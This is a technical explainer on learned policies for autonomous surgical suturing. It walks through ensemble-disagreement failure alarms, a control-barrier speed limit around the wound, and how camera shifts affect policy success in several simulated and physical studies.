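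An ensemble also takes a lot of computation to run. Four policies that each use 100 rounds of noise removal need a total of 400 passes through a network for every decision. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe ensembles as the long-standing default for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but list the computation needed to train and run several models as a drawback.

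### Setting the threshold

A variance of 0.5 mm² is hard to interpret without knowing what is normal for the task. Empleo and colleagues therefore ran the ensemble in familiar scenes and recorded how much its members disagreed. They modelled these calibration values with a normal distribution of mean *x̄* and spread *h*σ, where σ is presumably the standard deviation of the recorded values and *h* a factor that widens or narrows the distribution.

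A likelihood ratio test then checks each new value. It compares how well two models explain the value:

λ = *L*(θ̂<sub>0</sub> | *x*) / *L*(θ̂ | *x*)

The ratio divides the likelihood of the value under the calibration model by its likelihood under the best-fitting alternative. A ratio near 1 means that the calibration model fits the value about as well as the alternative does, while a ratio near 0 is evidence against the calibration model. The researchers set the significance level at 0.05, so if the calibration model is correct, 5% of the values from familiar scenes should still trigger the alarm.

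Empleo and colleagues do not specify the alternative model. If it is a normal distribution with the same spread and any mean, the alarm goes off when the new value lies more than 1.96 × *h*σ from *x̄*. With a calibration mean of 0.005 mm² and a σ of 0.002 mm², the upper threshold is about 0.009 mm² for *h* = 1 and about 0.013 mm² for *h* = 2. A larger *h* means fewer false alarms but more missed failures. They do not report the value they used.

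The 5% false-alarm rate also applies to each check, while a surgeon would care about the rate over the whole insertion. If a run contained 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Neighbouring checks use similar images, so the real chance is probably lower, but it could still be far above 5%. A normal distribution also fits a variance only roughly, because a variance can't be negative and is sometimes very large.

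### The dropped-needle test

Empleo and colleagues ran the dropped-needle scenario 12 times. The needle fell at timestep 8, and the detector reported an unfamiliar situation at timestep 30. By then, the robot had made five or six more decisions with an empty gripper, at four movements per decision.

They suggest the delay arose because the phantom or the instrument hid most of the needle, so the image changed little when the needle fell. The delay may also have arisen because the policies agreed with each other. The gripper held the needle throughout every demonstration, so all four policies may have learned to continue along the path whether or not the needle was there.

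Disagreement is a poor signal for that kind of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that checks separately for erratic failures and failures to make progress. It checks for erratic failures by measuring how much the distribution of a policy's predicted actions changes over time. To find a policy that consistently does the wrong thing, it uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, to assess whether the task is advancing. Sentinel detects failures as they occur but does not predict them.

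Empleo and colleagues combined the 12 runs in a way that makes the result hard to interpret. They gave the detector the maximum over all the runs, so strong disagreement in one run could trigger the alarm even if the other 11 showed none. A robot in use has only the run it is performing. If each undisturbed run had a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold at a given timestep, the maximum of 12 independent runs would exceed it 46% of the time, unless the calibration had used maxima too.

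Taking the maximum also affects the delay, because the combined curve crosses the threshold as soon as any one run does. If the needle fell at timestep 8 in all 12 runs, then 22 timesteps was the shortest delay among them.

The researchers displayed the alarms but let the policy continue after each one so that they could watch its behaviour, and nobody took control. They report that uncertainty rose markedly in every kind of test that created an unfamiliar situation, including moving the camera and moving the phantom after insertion. They do not report how many of these runs set off the alarm, or how often it went off in undisturbed runs. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version, *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning Framework for Robotic Suturing* (2026), again describes tests only in a simulator.

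### Why several valid paths can look like uncertainty

Policies can also disagree in situations that the demonstrations cover. If some demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, two policies may predict a move of 5 mm to the left and two a move of 5 mm to the right. All four moves are correct, but their variance is 25 mm², 5,000 times the variance for the policies that agreed in the earlier example. The alarm would probably go off, which would be useful here because averaging the four predictions would steer the needle into the obstacle that each diffusion policy avoids.

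Four predictions are too few to show reliably that they form two tight groups. A larger ensemble would make the groups easier to see, though it would not reduce this variance. Empleo and colleagues point out that describing such a distribution properly may take more samples than a computer can produce in time.

Even a single diffusion policy may go left on one occasion and right on the next, so the spread between four policies mixes differences in what they learned with random variation in sampling. Sampling each policy ten times would help to separate the two, since differences between samples from the same policy cannot come from its training, but it would take 4,000 passes per decision.

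The same difficulty arises without an obstacle. A needle can approach an entry point along many paths, but they all end at the same place. Predictions may therefore differ widely at the start of the movement and agree closely at the end, even when nothing is wrong. A single threshold for the whole run will be too strict early on or too lax near the tissue, where an error matters most. This problem probably affects the Danish policy more than forks in the path do, because a script generated all its demonstrations in one style.

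Xu and colleagues address this with a threshold that changes over time. Their method uses a set of successful runs to compute the typical score at each moment and a band around it. It reports a failure when a new run's score rises above the band. The band allows more variation at the start of a run than at the end. The method needs no recorded failures, which is an advantage because nobody can list in advance every way a policy might fail.

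### Alarms tested on other surgical tasks

Ensemble alarms have also been tested on real tissue. In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025) used five networks to control a physical dVRK as it pulled a piece of chicken or beef into a target shape, without a needle. A depth camera measured the tissue's surface, and the networks, trained only on a simulated soft box, predicted how the gripper should move.

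The ensemble succeeded in all 20 trials under familiar conditions. It succeeded in one of 15 trials with a poor grasp, an unfamiliar shape or a target that needed several different movements in sequence.

Thompson and colleagues found that the amount of disagreement between the networks was a poor guide to which trials would fail. The change in disagreement from the first prediction to the next was a much better guide. They measured how far each one separated successful trials from failed trials using Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For position, the divergence was 0.357 with the raw variance and 3.107 with the change. In successful trials, disagreement usually fell sharply after the first movement, so the alarm went off when it did not fall far enough.

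They set the thresholds on 30 trials and then ran 40 new ones. The table shows the results with a threshold on position alone and with thresholds on both position and rotation.

| | Position only | Position and rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that the alarm detected | 19 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| False alarms in trials that needed no help | 4 of 19 | 9 of 19 |

Thompson and colleagues report that the alarm raised the system's success rate from 47.5% to 95%, but this counts tasks that a person finished by remote control, and the policy itself did not improve. With the position threshold, the robot completed 15 of the 40 tasks alone, a person took over in 23, and two failed. In a further test with two arms, the same threshold triggered requests for help in seven of ten trials, although only one needed it, so a threshold may not work for a new task.

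This alarm decides at the start of the movement, using the first two predictions. That is early enough to prevent harm from a bad grasp, but the alarm can't detect a needle that falls halfway through an insertion.

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, tested a different kind of alarm against an ensemble. Their detector ignores whether policies agree and checks whether the scene responds to the robot's movements as it did in successful demonstrations. It works as follows:

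1. An image network compresses each camera image into a smaller set of numbers.
2. A second network receives four compressed images and the next four movement commands. It has learned to turn random noise into the compressed image that should follow.
3. The program runs this network backwards from the image that actually arrived. An expected image leads back to ordinary noise, while an unexpected one leads to values far from zero.
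4. The score is the squared size of those values, and the alarm goes off when it exceeds a threshold.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a way of setting limits from past examples without assuming a normal distribution. Huang and colleagues recorded 19 successful runs for each task and set the threshold at the highest score reached in any of them. If a new successful run is of the same kind as those 19, its peak score is equally likely to take any rank among the 20. The chance that it ranks first and causes a false alarm is therefore at most 1 in 20. Unlike the 5% in the Danish test, this limit on false alarms applies to the whole run. It no longer holds if new runs differ systematically from the original 19.

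They evaluated the detector on 320 failed and 80 successful runs of four tasks. Two tasks were simulated (picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post), and two used a physical dVRK (retracting artificial tissue and inserting a shunt). The comparison used an ensemble of three ACT policies, with an alarm adapted from Thompson and colleagues.

| Failure | Ensemble | New detector, wrist camera | New detector, fixed camera |
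|---|---|---|---|
| Needle dropped | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Needle slipping | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Needle starting in an unfamiliar place | 2 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Camera image frozen during shunt insertion | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| All 320 failures | 32.2% | 95.6% | 46.2% |
| False alarms in 80 successful runs | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0% |

The ensemble detected nearly all the dropped needles but hardly any of the unfamiliar starting positions, although it is supposed to be good at detecting unfamiliar inputs. A frozen image still looks familiar, so nothing in it would make the policies' outputs differ. Huang and colleagues also tried thresholds that changed over time, but the ensemble's detection rate stayed at 32.2%, so the fixed threshold was not this ensemble's main problem.

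Huang and colleagues did not test the Danish alarm, which uses diffusion policies and the amount of disagreement. They used the change in disagreement, and they built the ensemble as a baseline to compare with their own method. Still, their results are a good reason not to assume that disagreement will reveal most failures.

The wrist-camera detector's 95.6% detection rate covers 320 failures, 230 of which the researchers caused deliberately. It found 98.7% of these but only 87.8% of the 90 that arose naturally. Four training runs with different random numbers gave an average detection rate of 93.4%, with 4.7% false alarms. The wrist camera is a laboratory addition. With the fixed camera, whose view is closer to an endoscope's, the detector missed more than half of the failures.

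For the dropped needle, the average delay with the wrist camera was 0.44 seconds, or roughly three images at the simulator's rate of about six per second. The delay in the Danish test was 22 timesteps, but the comparison is rough because the camera, the task and the length of a timestep all differ. Huang and colleagues did not test suturing, but they expect longer tasks of this kind to need training data from every phase and from the transitions between phases.

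### A speed limit that depends on position

An alarm that misses a failure leaves the policy in control of the needle. The barrier limits how far the needle can then go. Empleo and colleagues define a safe region around the wound in the shape of an ellipsoid, with half-lengths *a*, *b* and *c* along its three axes. For a point at distances *D*<sub>x</sub>, *D*<sub>y</sub> and *D*<sub>z</sub> from the centre, they compute

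*h* = 1 − (*D*<sub>x</sub>²/*a*² + *D*<sub>y</sub>²/*b*² + *D*<sub>z</sub>²/*c*²)

(This *h* is unrelated to the factor in the alarm.) *h* is 1 at the centre, zero on the surface and negative outside. A function like this is a control barrier function if the robot can always choose a velocity that keeps its value from falling below zero.

One could simply stop the robot at the surface, but a moving arm can't stop instantly. The barrier therefore reduces the outward speed gradually as the surface gets closer. It requires the safe velocity *v*<sub>s</sub> to satisfy

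*n* · *v*<sub>s</sub> ≥ −α*h*

where *n* is an arrow of length 1 that points in the direction in which *h* rises fastest, which is inwards, and α is a gain that the engineer chooses. The product *n* · *v*<sub>s</sub> is the inward part of the velocity, so the condition limits the outward speed to α*h*. If the policy requests a velocity *v* that breaks this limit, the program makes the smallest change that restores it:

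*v*<sub>s</sub> = *v* + max(−*n* · *v* − α*h*, 0) *n*

A velocity that already satisfies the limit passes through unchanged.

Take a sphere with a radius of 10 mm, so that *a*, *b* and *c* are all 10 mm. The needle tip is 8 mm from the centre, the policy commands 5 mm/s straight outwards, and the gain is 5 mm/s. Then

*h* = 1 − 8²/10² = 0.36

and the permitted outward speed is 5 × 0.36 = 1.8 mm/s. The requested speed is 3.2 mm/s too high, so the program adds 3.2 mm/s inwards and the tip moves outwards at 1.8 mm/s. If the policy had also requested some sideways movement, that part would have stayed the same.

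| Distance from the centre | *h* | Highest outward speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 0.96 | 4.8 mm/s |
| 5 mm | 0.75 | 3.75 mm/s |
| 8 mm | 0.36 | 1.8 mm/s |
| 9.5 mm | 0.0975 | 0.49 mm/s |
| 10 mm | 0 | 0 |

If the policy kept commanding 5 mm/s outwards, the tip would be about 9.2 mm from the centre after one second and 9.7 mm after two, and it would never reach the surface. Without the barrier, it would be 13 mm from the centre after one second, 3 mm outside the region.

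### When the wound moves and the region does not

The calculation uses the distance to the centre of the region, which is not necessarily the centre of the wound. If the tissue slides 5 mm directly away from the tip, the tip is then 13 mm from the centre of the wound and should count as 3 mm outside the safe region. But if the region is fixed in space, the tip is still 8 mm from its centre, so *h* stays at 0.36 and the barrier still permits the tip to move away from the wound at 1.8 mm/s.

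If the region followed the wound, *h* would be 1 − 13²/10² = −0.69, and the formula would require the tip to move inwards at 3.45 mm/s or more. This would return the tip to the region, but a sudden reversal with the needle in the tissue might also cause harm.

Empleo and colleagues set the ellipsoid by hand in their test and do not describe tracking the wound. For clinical use, they suggest that the surgeon could draw the region on a screen, or that the team could define it before the operation and match it to the patient with computer vision. With either method, the barrier depends on measuring where the tissue is, although a learned policy was supposed to reduce the need for such measurement.

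Even a correctly placed region prevents only some errors, because *h* depends only on position. The needle can twist or drag sideways through the tissue while its tip stays inside the ellipsoid. It is also somewhat unclear which point the barrier protects, because the equations refer to the end of the robot's instrument but the test used the tip of the needle. If the program calculates the tip's position from the gripper's position, the result will be wrong when the needle slips in the jaws.

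The barrier activates when the needle's tip enters the region, and it stops the needle from leaving. A complete stitch, however, ends with a gripper pulling the needle out. The Danish policy stops before that step, so Empleo and colleagues did not need a rule for switching the barrier off. A system that sewed whole stitches would need one, and so would a surgeon who took over while the barrier was still active, which their design allows.

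### What the guarantee assumes

The mathematical guarantee comes from *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems* (Molnar, Cosner and colleagues, 2021), which proved that a robot can stay inside a safe region without a detailed model of its masses and forces, provided that another controller makes it follow the safe velocity closely enough. This is attractive for a da Vinci because its cable-driven instruments are hard to model.

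The proof requires the difference between the actual and the safe velocity to shrink exponentially, at a rate λ greater than α. In other words, the robot must correct its velocity faster than the barrier allows it to approach the surface. Molnar and colleagues simulated a robot steering past obstacles, using a simple controller with a gain of 1 per second. The robot stayed safe with α at 0.1 or 0.2 per second but not at 0.5 or 1. It failed at 0.5 even though the gain was greater than α, probably because the controller did not follow a changing velocity exactly, so the velocity difference did not shrink exponentially as the proof requires.

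The gain α in the Danish formula also needs converting before it can be compared with λ. Empleo and colleagues give the gradient of *h* a length of 1, so α is a speed, whereas λ is a rate per second. In the example with the 10 mm sphere, a gain of 5 mm/s corresponds to a rate of at most 1 per second, so the controller would need a λ above 1 per second.

Shen, Kim and Sloth (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control*, write that the rate λ is often unavailable and that engineers then have to tune α by hand. Their method uses a neural network to estimate λ from recorded movements and allows for the chance that the estimate is wrong, so the safety guarantee is probabilistic. They tested it on a UR5e, a commercial robot arm.

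The proof makes further demands on the start of the movement and on outside forces:

- The robot must start far enough inside the region to allow for its initial velocity error. A tip that is barely inside and moving outwards quickly is not covered.
- Outside disturbances must have a known limit. Even then, the guarantee applies to a larger region, and the extra margin grows with the disturbance.

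The disturbances on a dVRK may be considerable. The joint sensors sit at the motor end of the cables, and because the cables have slack, the instrument may not be where the sensors indicate. The instruments also bend when they press on tissue. Empleo and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say the assumed disturbance should reflect the largest expected error. If the measured position is 1 mm off, the barrier can keep the measured tip inside the ellipsoid while the real tip is outside.

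A barrier can keep a larger safety margin when its information is poor. *SSP* (2026) describes a safety filter for surgical policies that uses a neural network to predict how the system will change, and shrinks the safe region when the network's prediction error is larger. If the 10 mm sphere shrank to 9 mm, for example, the outward speed permitted at 8 mm would fall from 1.8 to about 1.05 mm/s. The barrier in the Danish design keeps the same limit however much the ensemble's policies disagree.

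### The offline test of the barrier

Empleo and colleagues did not test the barrier while controlling the simulated robot, because the simulator limited velocity control to 1 Hz. At that rate, a barrier can fail even if every calculation is correct. With the tip again at 8 mm but the gain raised to 20 mm/s, the barrier would permit up to 7.2 mm/s, so it would pass a 5 mm/s command unchanged. One second later, at the next correction, the tip would be 3 mm outside the sphere. At the dVRK's 100 Hz, the tip would move only 0.05 mm between corrections.

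They instead recorded the path of the needle tip during one run and applied the barrier to it afterwards. The ellipsoid lay midway between the entry and exit points, and the barrier became active once the tip was inside. The recorded path later left the ellipsoid, but the corrected path stayed within it and *h* never fell below zero.

This confirms that the formula works as intended on a realistic path, but it doesn't test the policy's response, because a recorded path doesn't change when the barrier alters a movement. In a live run, the needle would stop short of where the policy had sent it, and the next image would show a position that might not appear in any demonstration. The policy might adapt, or it might keep commanding movements beyond the limit. The barrier could therefore cause the kind of unfamiliar situation the alarm is meant to detect, and Empleo and colleagues did not run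 the barrier and the alarm together.

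## Tests that move the camera

When a surgeon moves the endoscope, the whole image changes, even though the needle and the wound stay where they are. A policy that learned from one fixed view may then send the needle to the wrong place. Researchers can use a simulator to measure how often that happens.

### How far a small movement shifts the target

Suppose the entry point lies 100 mm straight ahead of the camera. If the camera turns by 5 degrees, the entry point appears where a point

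100 mm × tan 5° = 8.7 mm

to one side used to appear. A policy that reads the image as if the camera had not moved will place the entry point 8.7 mm from its true position. If the camera also slides 10 mm sideways, the error can grow to 18.7 mm.

These are large errors for a stitch. SurgicAI accepted a needle tip within 5 mm of the entry point, and the AMBF competition used a square that extended 2.5 mm to each side of it. At this distance, turning the camera by more than about 1.4 degrees would cause an error of more than 2.5 mm. The error also grows with distance, so a 5-degree turn shifts a target 200 mm away by 17.5 mm.

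An endoscope pivots at the port where it enters the body, so turning it also moves its tip. With 100 mm of a straight endoscope inside the body, a 5-degree turn moves the tip 8.7 mm in the same direction. The view of a target 100 mm beyond the tip then shifts by about 17.5 mm, twice as much as if the camera had turned in place. A simulator that chooses the turn and the slide independently will also produce pairs that nearly cancel at the target. If the camera slides 10 mm to the left and turns 5 degrees to the right, the target shifts by only 1.3 mm. But an instrument halfway between the camera and the tissue shifts by 5.6 mm, so it seems to have moved relative to the wound.

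Whether the robot misses by the full amount depends on what the policy compares. It may take the position of the entry point from the image and the position of the gripper from the joint sensors. To combine them, it needs the relation between the camera's coordinates and the robot's:

*p*<sub>robot</sub> = *R* *p*<sub>camera</sub> + *t*

Here *R* is the camera's rotation and *t* its position. A policy trained with a fixed camera does not receive *R* and *t* as inputs. It learns their values implicitly as part of θ, and those values become wrong as soon as the camera moves. The resulting error stays the same size until the needle touches the tissue.

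A policy may instead compare the needle tip with the entry point in the same image, since both shift together when the camera moves. If the tip has 20 mm to go and the camera has turned by 5 degrees about its line of sight, the policy steers 5 degrees off course and would miss by 1.7 mm without further images. But each new image shows a smaller gap, so the error shrinks as the needle approaches. Researchers have to move the camera to find out which of these two methods a network has learned.

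### Five simulated tasks with the camera in place

SuFIA-BC (2025), a set of simulated surgical tasks built on ORBIT-Surgical, includes such a test. Its developers recorded 50 demonstrations of each task, with people steering the simulated arms through virtual-reality controllers. The tasks were:

- **Tissue retraction:** grasp a piece of soft skin at a marked point on its edge and lift it.
- **Needle lift:** pick up a needle and raise it to a set height.
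- **Needle handover:** pick up a needle with the right arm and pass it to the left arm.
- **Suture pad:** pick up a needle and thread it through a hole in the middle of a pad.
- **Block transfer:** lift a training block off a peg board and move it to another peg.

The developers compared four policies. Three used ACT, one with a single camera, one with added wrist cameras and one with a point cloud, which is a set of 3D points marking the visible surfaces. The point cloud came from the main camera's depth image. The fourth policy, 3D Diffusion Policy (DP3), also used a point cloud but generated its movements by removing noise. All four also received the robot's joint positions.

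The table shows how often each policy succeeded in 50 trials with the camera in its usual place.

| Task | ACT, one camera | ACT, with wrist cameras | ACT, point cloud | DP3, point cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue retraction | 98% | 100% | 58% | 80% |
| Needle lift | 68% | 70% | 70% | 88% |
| Needle handover | 14% | 42% | 34% | 58% |
| Suture pad | 48% | 40% | 36% | 46% |
| Block transfer | 78% | 46% | 68% | 30% |

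No policy was best at every task, and the policies' average success rates over the five tasks were close, from 53% to 61%. No policy succeeded even half the time on the suture pad, the task most like suturing. Some of the differences between policies arose because the point clouds carried no colour. In tissue retraction, a red marker showed the image-based policies where to grasp. In block transfer, the developers found that policies using point clouds had trouble telling the arm, the block and the pegs apart.

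The developers also trained the policies on fewer demonstrations and watched how they failed. With 30 to 40 demonstrations, a policy might miss the object and continue as if it had grasped it. Even with 50, policies misjudged positions and lost their grip. A shifted camera makes a miss more likely, and a policy that continues after missing cannot recover.

### Small shifts and a swapped view

In the small-shift test, the developers moved the main camera by up to 1 cm and turned it by up to 5 degrees on every axis. If the sideways shifts and turns all reached their limits and added up, a target 100 mm away would seem to move by more than 26 mm. In the other test, they gave policies trained on the endoscope's view a view from outside, and vice versa.

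They ran 20 trials per condition and reported the results in a bar chart rather than a table.

| Policy | After a small shift | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| ACT, one camera | Large drop | Large drop on every task |
| ACT, with wrist cameras | Little change | Large drop on every task |
| ACT, point cloud | Little change | Much smaller drop |
| DP3, point cloud | Little change | Much smaller drop |

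After the swap, the point-cloud policies did best at lifting needles, threading the pad and retracting tissue. With 20 trials, a single success or failure changes the rate by five percentage points, so small differences between policies mean little. Some success rates also started too low to fall much. For example, the single-camera policy succeeded in only 14% of needle handovers before anyone moved the camera.

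The single-camera policy probably failed because it had learned a fixed relation between image and robot and had no other view to correct it. A wrist camera moves with the gripper, so moving the main camera doesn't change how the wrist image relates to the gripper. This gave the multi-camera policy some protection from small shifts, but it failed after the swap even though its wrist cameras were in their usual positions. It may have needed the main view to find distant objects. Alternatively, the wrist images may have provided enough information, but the unfamiliar main image may have disrupted the policy's output because the network combines all the images in one calculation.

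The swap is a much harder test than a small shift. A movement towards the camera in one view may be a movement across the image in the other, so the policy has to interpret the image in a way it did not learn from the demonstrations. Surgeons would rarely change the view that much while placing a stitch, so the small shifts are more relevant to suturing, although ordinary endoscope movements can be larger.

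### Why a point cloud is less sensitive

A depth camera measures the distance *Z* to the surface at each point (*u*, *v*) of the image. A program can then calculate how far the surface lies to the side of the camera and above or below it:

*X* = (*u* − *c*<sub>x</sub>) *Z*/*f*  and  *Y* = (*v* − *c*<sub>y</sub>) *Z*/*f*

where (*c*<sub>x</sub>, *c*<sub>y</sub>) is the centre of the image and *f* the focal length in pixels. Using *R* and *t*, the program converts the result to the robot's coordinates.

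In the earlier example, the target was 100 mm straight ahead. After the camera turns 5 degrees, it measures the target as 8.7 mm to one side and 99.6 mm ahead. If the program is given the angle of the turn, it can rotate these numbers back to 0 mm to the side and 100 mm ahead. The policy then receives the same position as before.

The conversion can't restore surfaces that are now hidden from the camera. For example, a camera above the needle might capture its whole arc, but the gripper might block half of it from a camera at the side. This probably explains why the point-cloud policies still succeeded less often after the swap.

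The principle also works outside simulation. The Carnegie Mellon thesis *view generalizable manipulation policies* describes ArticuBot, a robot system that opens objects with moving parts. ArticuBot uses point clouds in the robot's coordinates and kept working with camera positions absent from its training data. But a suture needle is a much smaller target, so errors that are harmless when a robot pulls a handle could ruin a stitch.

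### What the simulator makes easy

A simulator gives the exact position and orientation of its camera. If a program on a physical robot kept using the old *R* and *t* after the camera turned 5 degrees, every point at 100 mm would be 8.7 mm out of place, and the point cloud would lose its advantage. Errors of this kind are common in surgical robots. In *FlowScope*, Han, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) write that the instrument positions recorded by clinical systems do not match where the instruments appear in the image, because of errors in calibration and in calculating the arm's position.

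*Visuomotor Grasping with World Models for Surgical Robots* (2025) tested this problem on a physical robot. The researchers added errors to the camera position stored in the software and gave the controller no information about them. They also tested four other disturbances: a new background, moving targets, image noise and errors in the gripper's commanded position. Across all five, the weighted success rate was 61%, which they describe as 9% below the rate without disturbances. Moving targets gave the lowest rate, 55%, so the rate with camera errors was at least that high. The camera errors were the same size as those used in the controller's training, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

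The SuFIA-BC developers also removed the background from the policies' point clouds, leaving the arms and the objects needed for the task. A simulator can do this perfectly because it labels each pixel with the object it belongs to. On a physical robot, another network has to find the needle in the image, and if it misses half the needle, the policy doesn't receive the points for that half.

Depth is harder to measure physically too. A stereo endoscope calculates it from the disparity, the difference between a point's positions in the left and right images. An error of Δ*d* pixels in the disparity causes a depth error of about

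Δ*Z* = *Z*² Δ*d* / (*f* *b*)

where *b* is the distance between the lenses. With lenses 5 mm apart, a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a target 100 mm away, an error of one pixel shifts the point by 2 mm. Han and colleagues warn that the networks they used to estimate depth and motion can go wrong at the edges of hidden areas, on shiny highlights and on smooth tissue. A needle is thin, shiny and often partly hidden, so it is likely to suffer from several of these problems at once.

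The multi-camera result has a different weakness, because none of the tests shifted the wrist cameras, as the SuFIA-BC developers point out. Han and colleagues note that keyhole surgery normally offers only the endoscope's view. For a hospital without wrist cameras, the relevant result for an image-based policy is the single-camera one, and that policy failed under small shifts.

The SuFIA-BC pad, like the AMBF pad, has a ready-made hole. In solid tissue, a needle 3 mm off target still goes in, but in the wrong place. The simulated success rates after a camera shift therefore mainly measure how well a policy still finds its target, rather than the quality of the stitch.

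### Point clouds did worse with unfamiliar needles

The SuFIA-BC developers also changed the needle. After training their policies to lift one needle, they tested them on four others of different sizes and irregular shapes. The table gives the success rates over 50 trials with each needle.

| Needle | ACT, one camera | ACT, with wrist cameras | ACT, point cloud | DP3, point cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
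| N1, used in training | 68% | 70% | 70% | 88% |
| N2 | 24% | 44% | 26% | 18% |
| N3 | 32% | 36% | 22% | 24% |
| N4 | 38% | 56% | 24% | 16% |
| N5 | 30% | 68% | 8% | 14% |
| Average of N2 to N5 | 31% | 51% | 20% | 18% |

DP3 performed best of the policies with the training needle but worst, on average, with the other needles. The multi-camera policy performed best with every unfamiliar needle, and its performance barely dropped with N5.

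A point cloud describes the needle's shape in detail, and the developers think the policies became too dependent on that shape. N2 and N3 are smaller than the training needle, and the point-cloud policies often closed the gripper slightly above them and sometimes moved it away from them. The image-based policies could also use colour and texture, which vary less between needles.

The choice of input therefore makes a policy more robust to one kind of change but less robust to another, so success after a camera shift is poor evidence of general robustness. For suturing, the weakness with needles may be the easier one to manage, because a hospital could restrict a policy to the needles in its training data but couldn't stop surgeons from moving the endoscope. The developers didn't report a test that changed the needle and the camera together, so it is unknown which policy would do best if both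 were unfamiliar.

### The Danish test with a moved camera

Empleo and colleagues moved the camera mainly to test their detector for unfamiliar situations, which measures how much four policies disagree. They ran the needle insertion eight times, each from a different poor angle, clearly unlike the single good view in the training data. Disagreement rose well above its normal level, and the detector flagged the situation as unfamiliar throughout the test.

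As with the dropped needle, they gave the detector the maximum of all the runs, so a single very bad angle may account for the whole result. They don't report how far they moved the camera.

The policy kept trying to insert the needle while the alarm was on. Empleo and colleagues call its behaviour corrective and the policy robust to the change. They don't give a success rate, so the claim is hard to assess. A policy can steer towards the pad from a strange angle and still miss the entry point by several millimetres.

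The alarms were useful only if the policy couldn't cope with the new views. Testing this would require moving the camera in small steps, say 1 degree at a time, and recording the success rate and alarm rate at each step. A good alarm would stay off while the policy succeeded and go off near the angle where the policy began to fail. The Danish test used only views chosen to be bad, so it can't show what that angle is.

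An alarm at every new view would be a nuisance in ordinary surgery. Empleo and colleagues write that a policy should often work from any viewpoint. If the surgeon had to take over each time the camera moved, the policy could sew only while the endoscope stayed in the position used for training. After enough unnecessary alarms, surgeons might also start to ignore them.

The same signal could be more useful before the robot starts, when the surgeon could adjust the endoscope until the policies agree. Empleo and colleagues suggest something similar for gallbladder removal, where the surgeon must keep certain anatomical landmarks in view.

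They describe the moved camera as a poor initial view. If a surgeon moved the endoscope during an insertion, the Danish policy would have a further problem because it uses the last four observations. Just after the movement, some of those images would show the old view and some the new one, and the policy might steer the needle as if the tissue had moved.

### Training on many viewpoints

A more direct remedy is to show the policy many viewpoints during training. *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) did this with a physical phantom of the abdomen. One robot arm held a stereo endoscope and another a bowel grasper. A surgeon used a separate instrument to point to a piece of bowel, which the robot had to grasp. The robot then had to wait for the surgeon to take the other end before pulling the bowel straight and holding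 it under tension. The task involved no needle or suturing.

Their policy extends ACT with five small networks, called experts, one for each phase of the task. Another network estimates the probability of each phase from the images, and the program uses the probabilities to mix the experts' movements:

*â* = Σ π<sub>h</sub> μ<sub>h</sub>

where π<sub>h</sub> is the probability of phase *h* and μ<sub>h</sub> the movement that its expert proposes. Suppose the policy is 90% sure that it should hold still and 10% sure that it should pull. If the pulling expert proposes 5 mm, the instrument moves 0.5 mm.

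The policy received only the two endoscope images, although the arm's position was available, so it couldn't learn a fixed relation between the joint sensors and the camera. It also expressed its movements in the camera's coordinates, so "left" meant left in the image from any viewpoint. To carry out these movements, the robot still needs to know which way the camera points. But if its estimate of that angle is off by 5 degrees, a 10 mm movement ends only 0.9 mm from its target, and the next image shows the error.

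Mazza and colleagues recorded 120 demonstrations with the endoscope in one position and 50 from random angles. Two medical students and a surgical resident judged the final image of each run by majority vote, without knowing which policy had produced it.

| Test | ACT | ACT with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed view, familiar conditions | 10 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Fixed-view training, four unfamiliar conditions | 6 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
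| Pig bowel removed from the body | Not tested | 12 of 15 |
| New viewpoints, after training on all 170 demonstrations | Not tested | 18 of 22 |

The study tested each policy five times in each of four unfamiliar conditions: a slightly different camera angle, new parts of the bowel, dim light, and fat covering part of the view. Its table combines each policy's 20 trials, so it doesn't show the effect of the camera angle alone.

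After training with varied views, the policy succeeded in 82% of trials from viewpoints not used in training, including clear changes of zoom and orientation. This is close to the earlier version's 85% from the single view it was trained on. The result is encouraging for surgery because the policy used no wrist cameras or point clouds and needed fairly few demonstrations.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the varied views. Mazza and colleagues did not report how the fixed-view policy performed from the same 22 viewpoints, and the retrained policy also had 50 more demonstrations to learn from. They could have separated the effect of varied views from that of extra data by training another policy on 170 demonstrations from one camera position and testing it from those 22 viewpoints.

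The bowel task also tolerates larger errors than suturing. A grasper that closes 5 mm from the indicated point may still hold the bowel well enough to pull it straight, but a stitch 5 mm out of place may leave a gap. Depth may be a particular problem. Mazza and colleagues found that poor depth perception contributed to failed grasps in early trials on live pigs, for which they give examples but no success rate. They plan to add depth measurements from the stereo images.

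### Generating more views without more demonstrations

Recording new demonstrations for every camera position takes time, but a simulator can supply much of the variation in camera position. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Imperfect Kinematics in Surgical Robotics Through Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Learning*, trained a controller to follow a given path, starting each simulated run with the camera displaced by up to 2 cm and turned by up to 10 degrees. They also added errors to the joint readings, so the controller had to learn when to rely on the image over the sensors.

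The controller uses the positions of five points on the instrument instead of the whole image, which removes differences in lighting and texture between the simulator and the physical robot from its input. In simulation it followed the path with an average error of about 1.2 mm, compared with 0.6 mm for a version that was given the exact state of the robot. On the physical dVRK, a person has to mark the five points in the first image before software can track them. In surgery, blood or tissue could hide a point, and somebody might have to mark it again.

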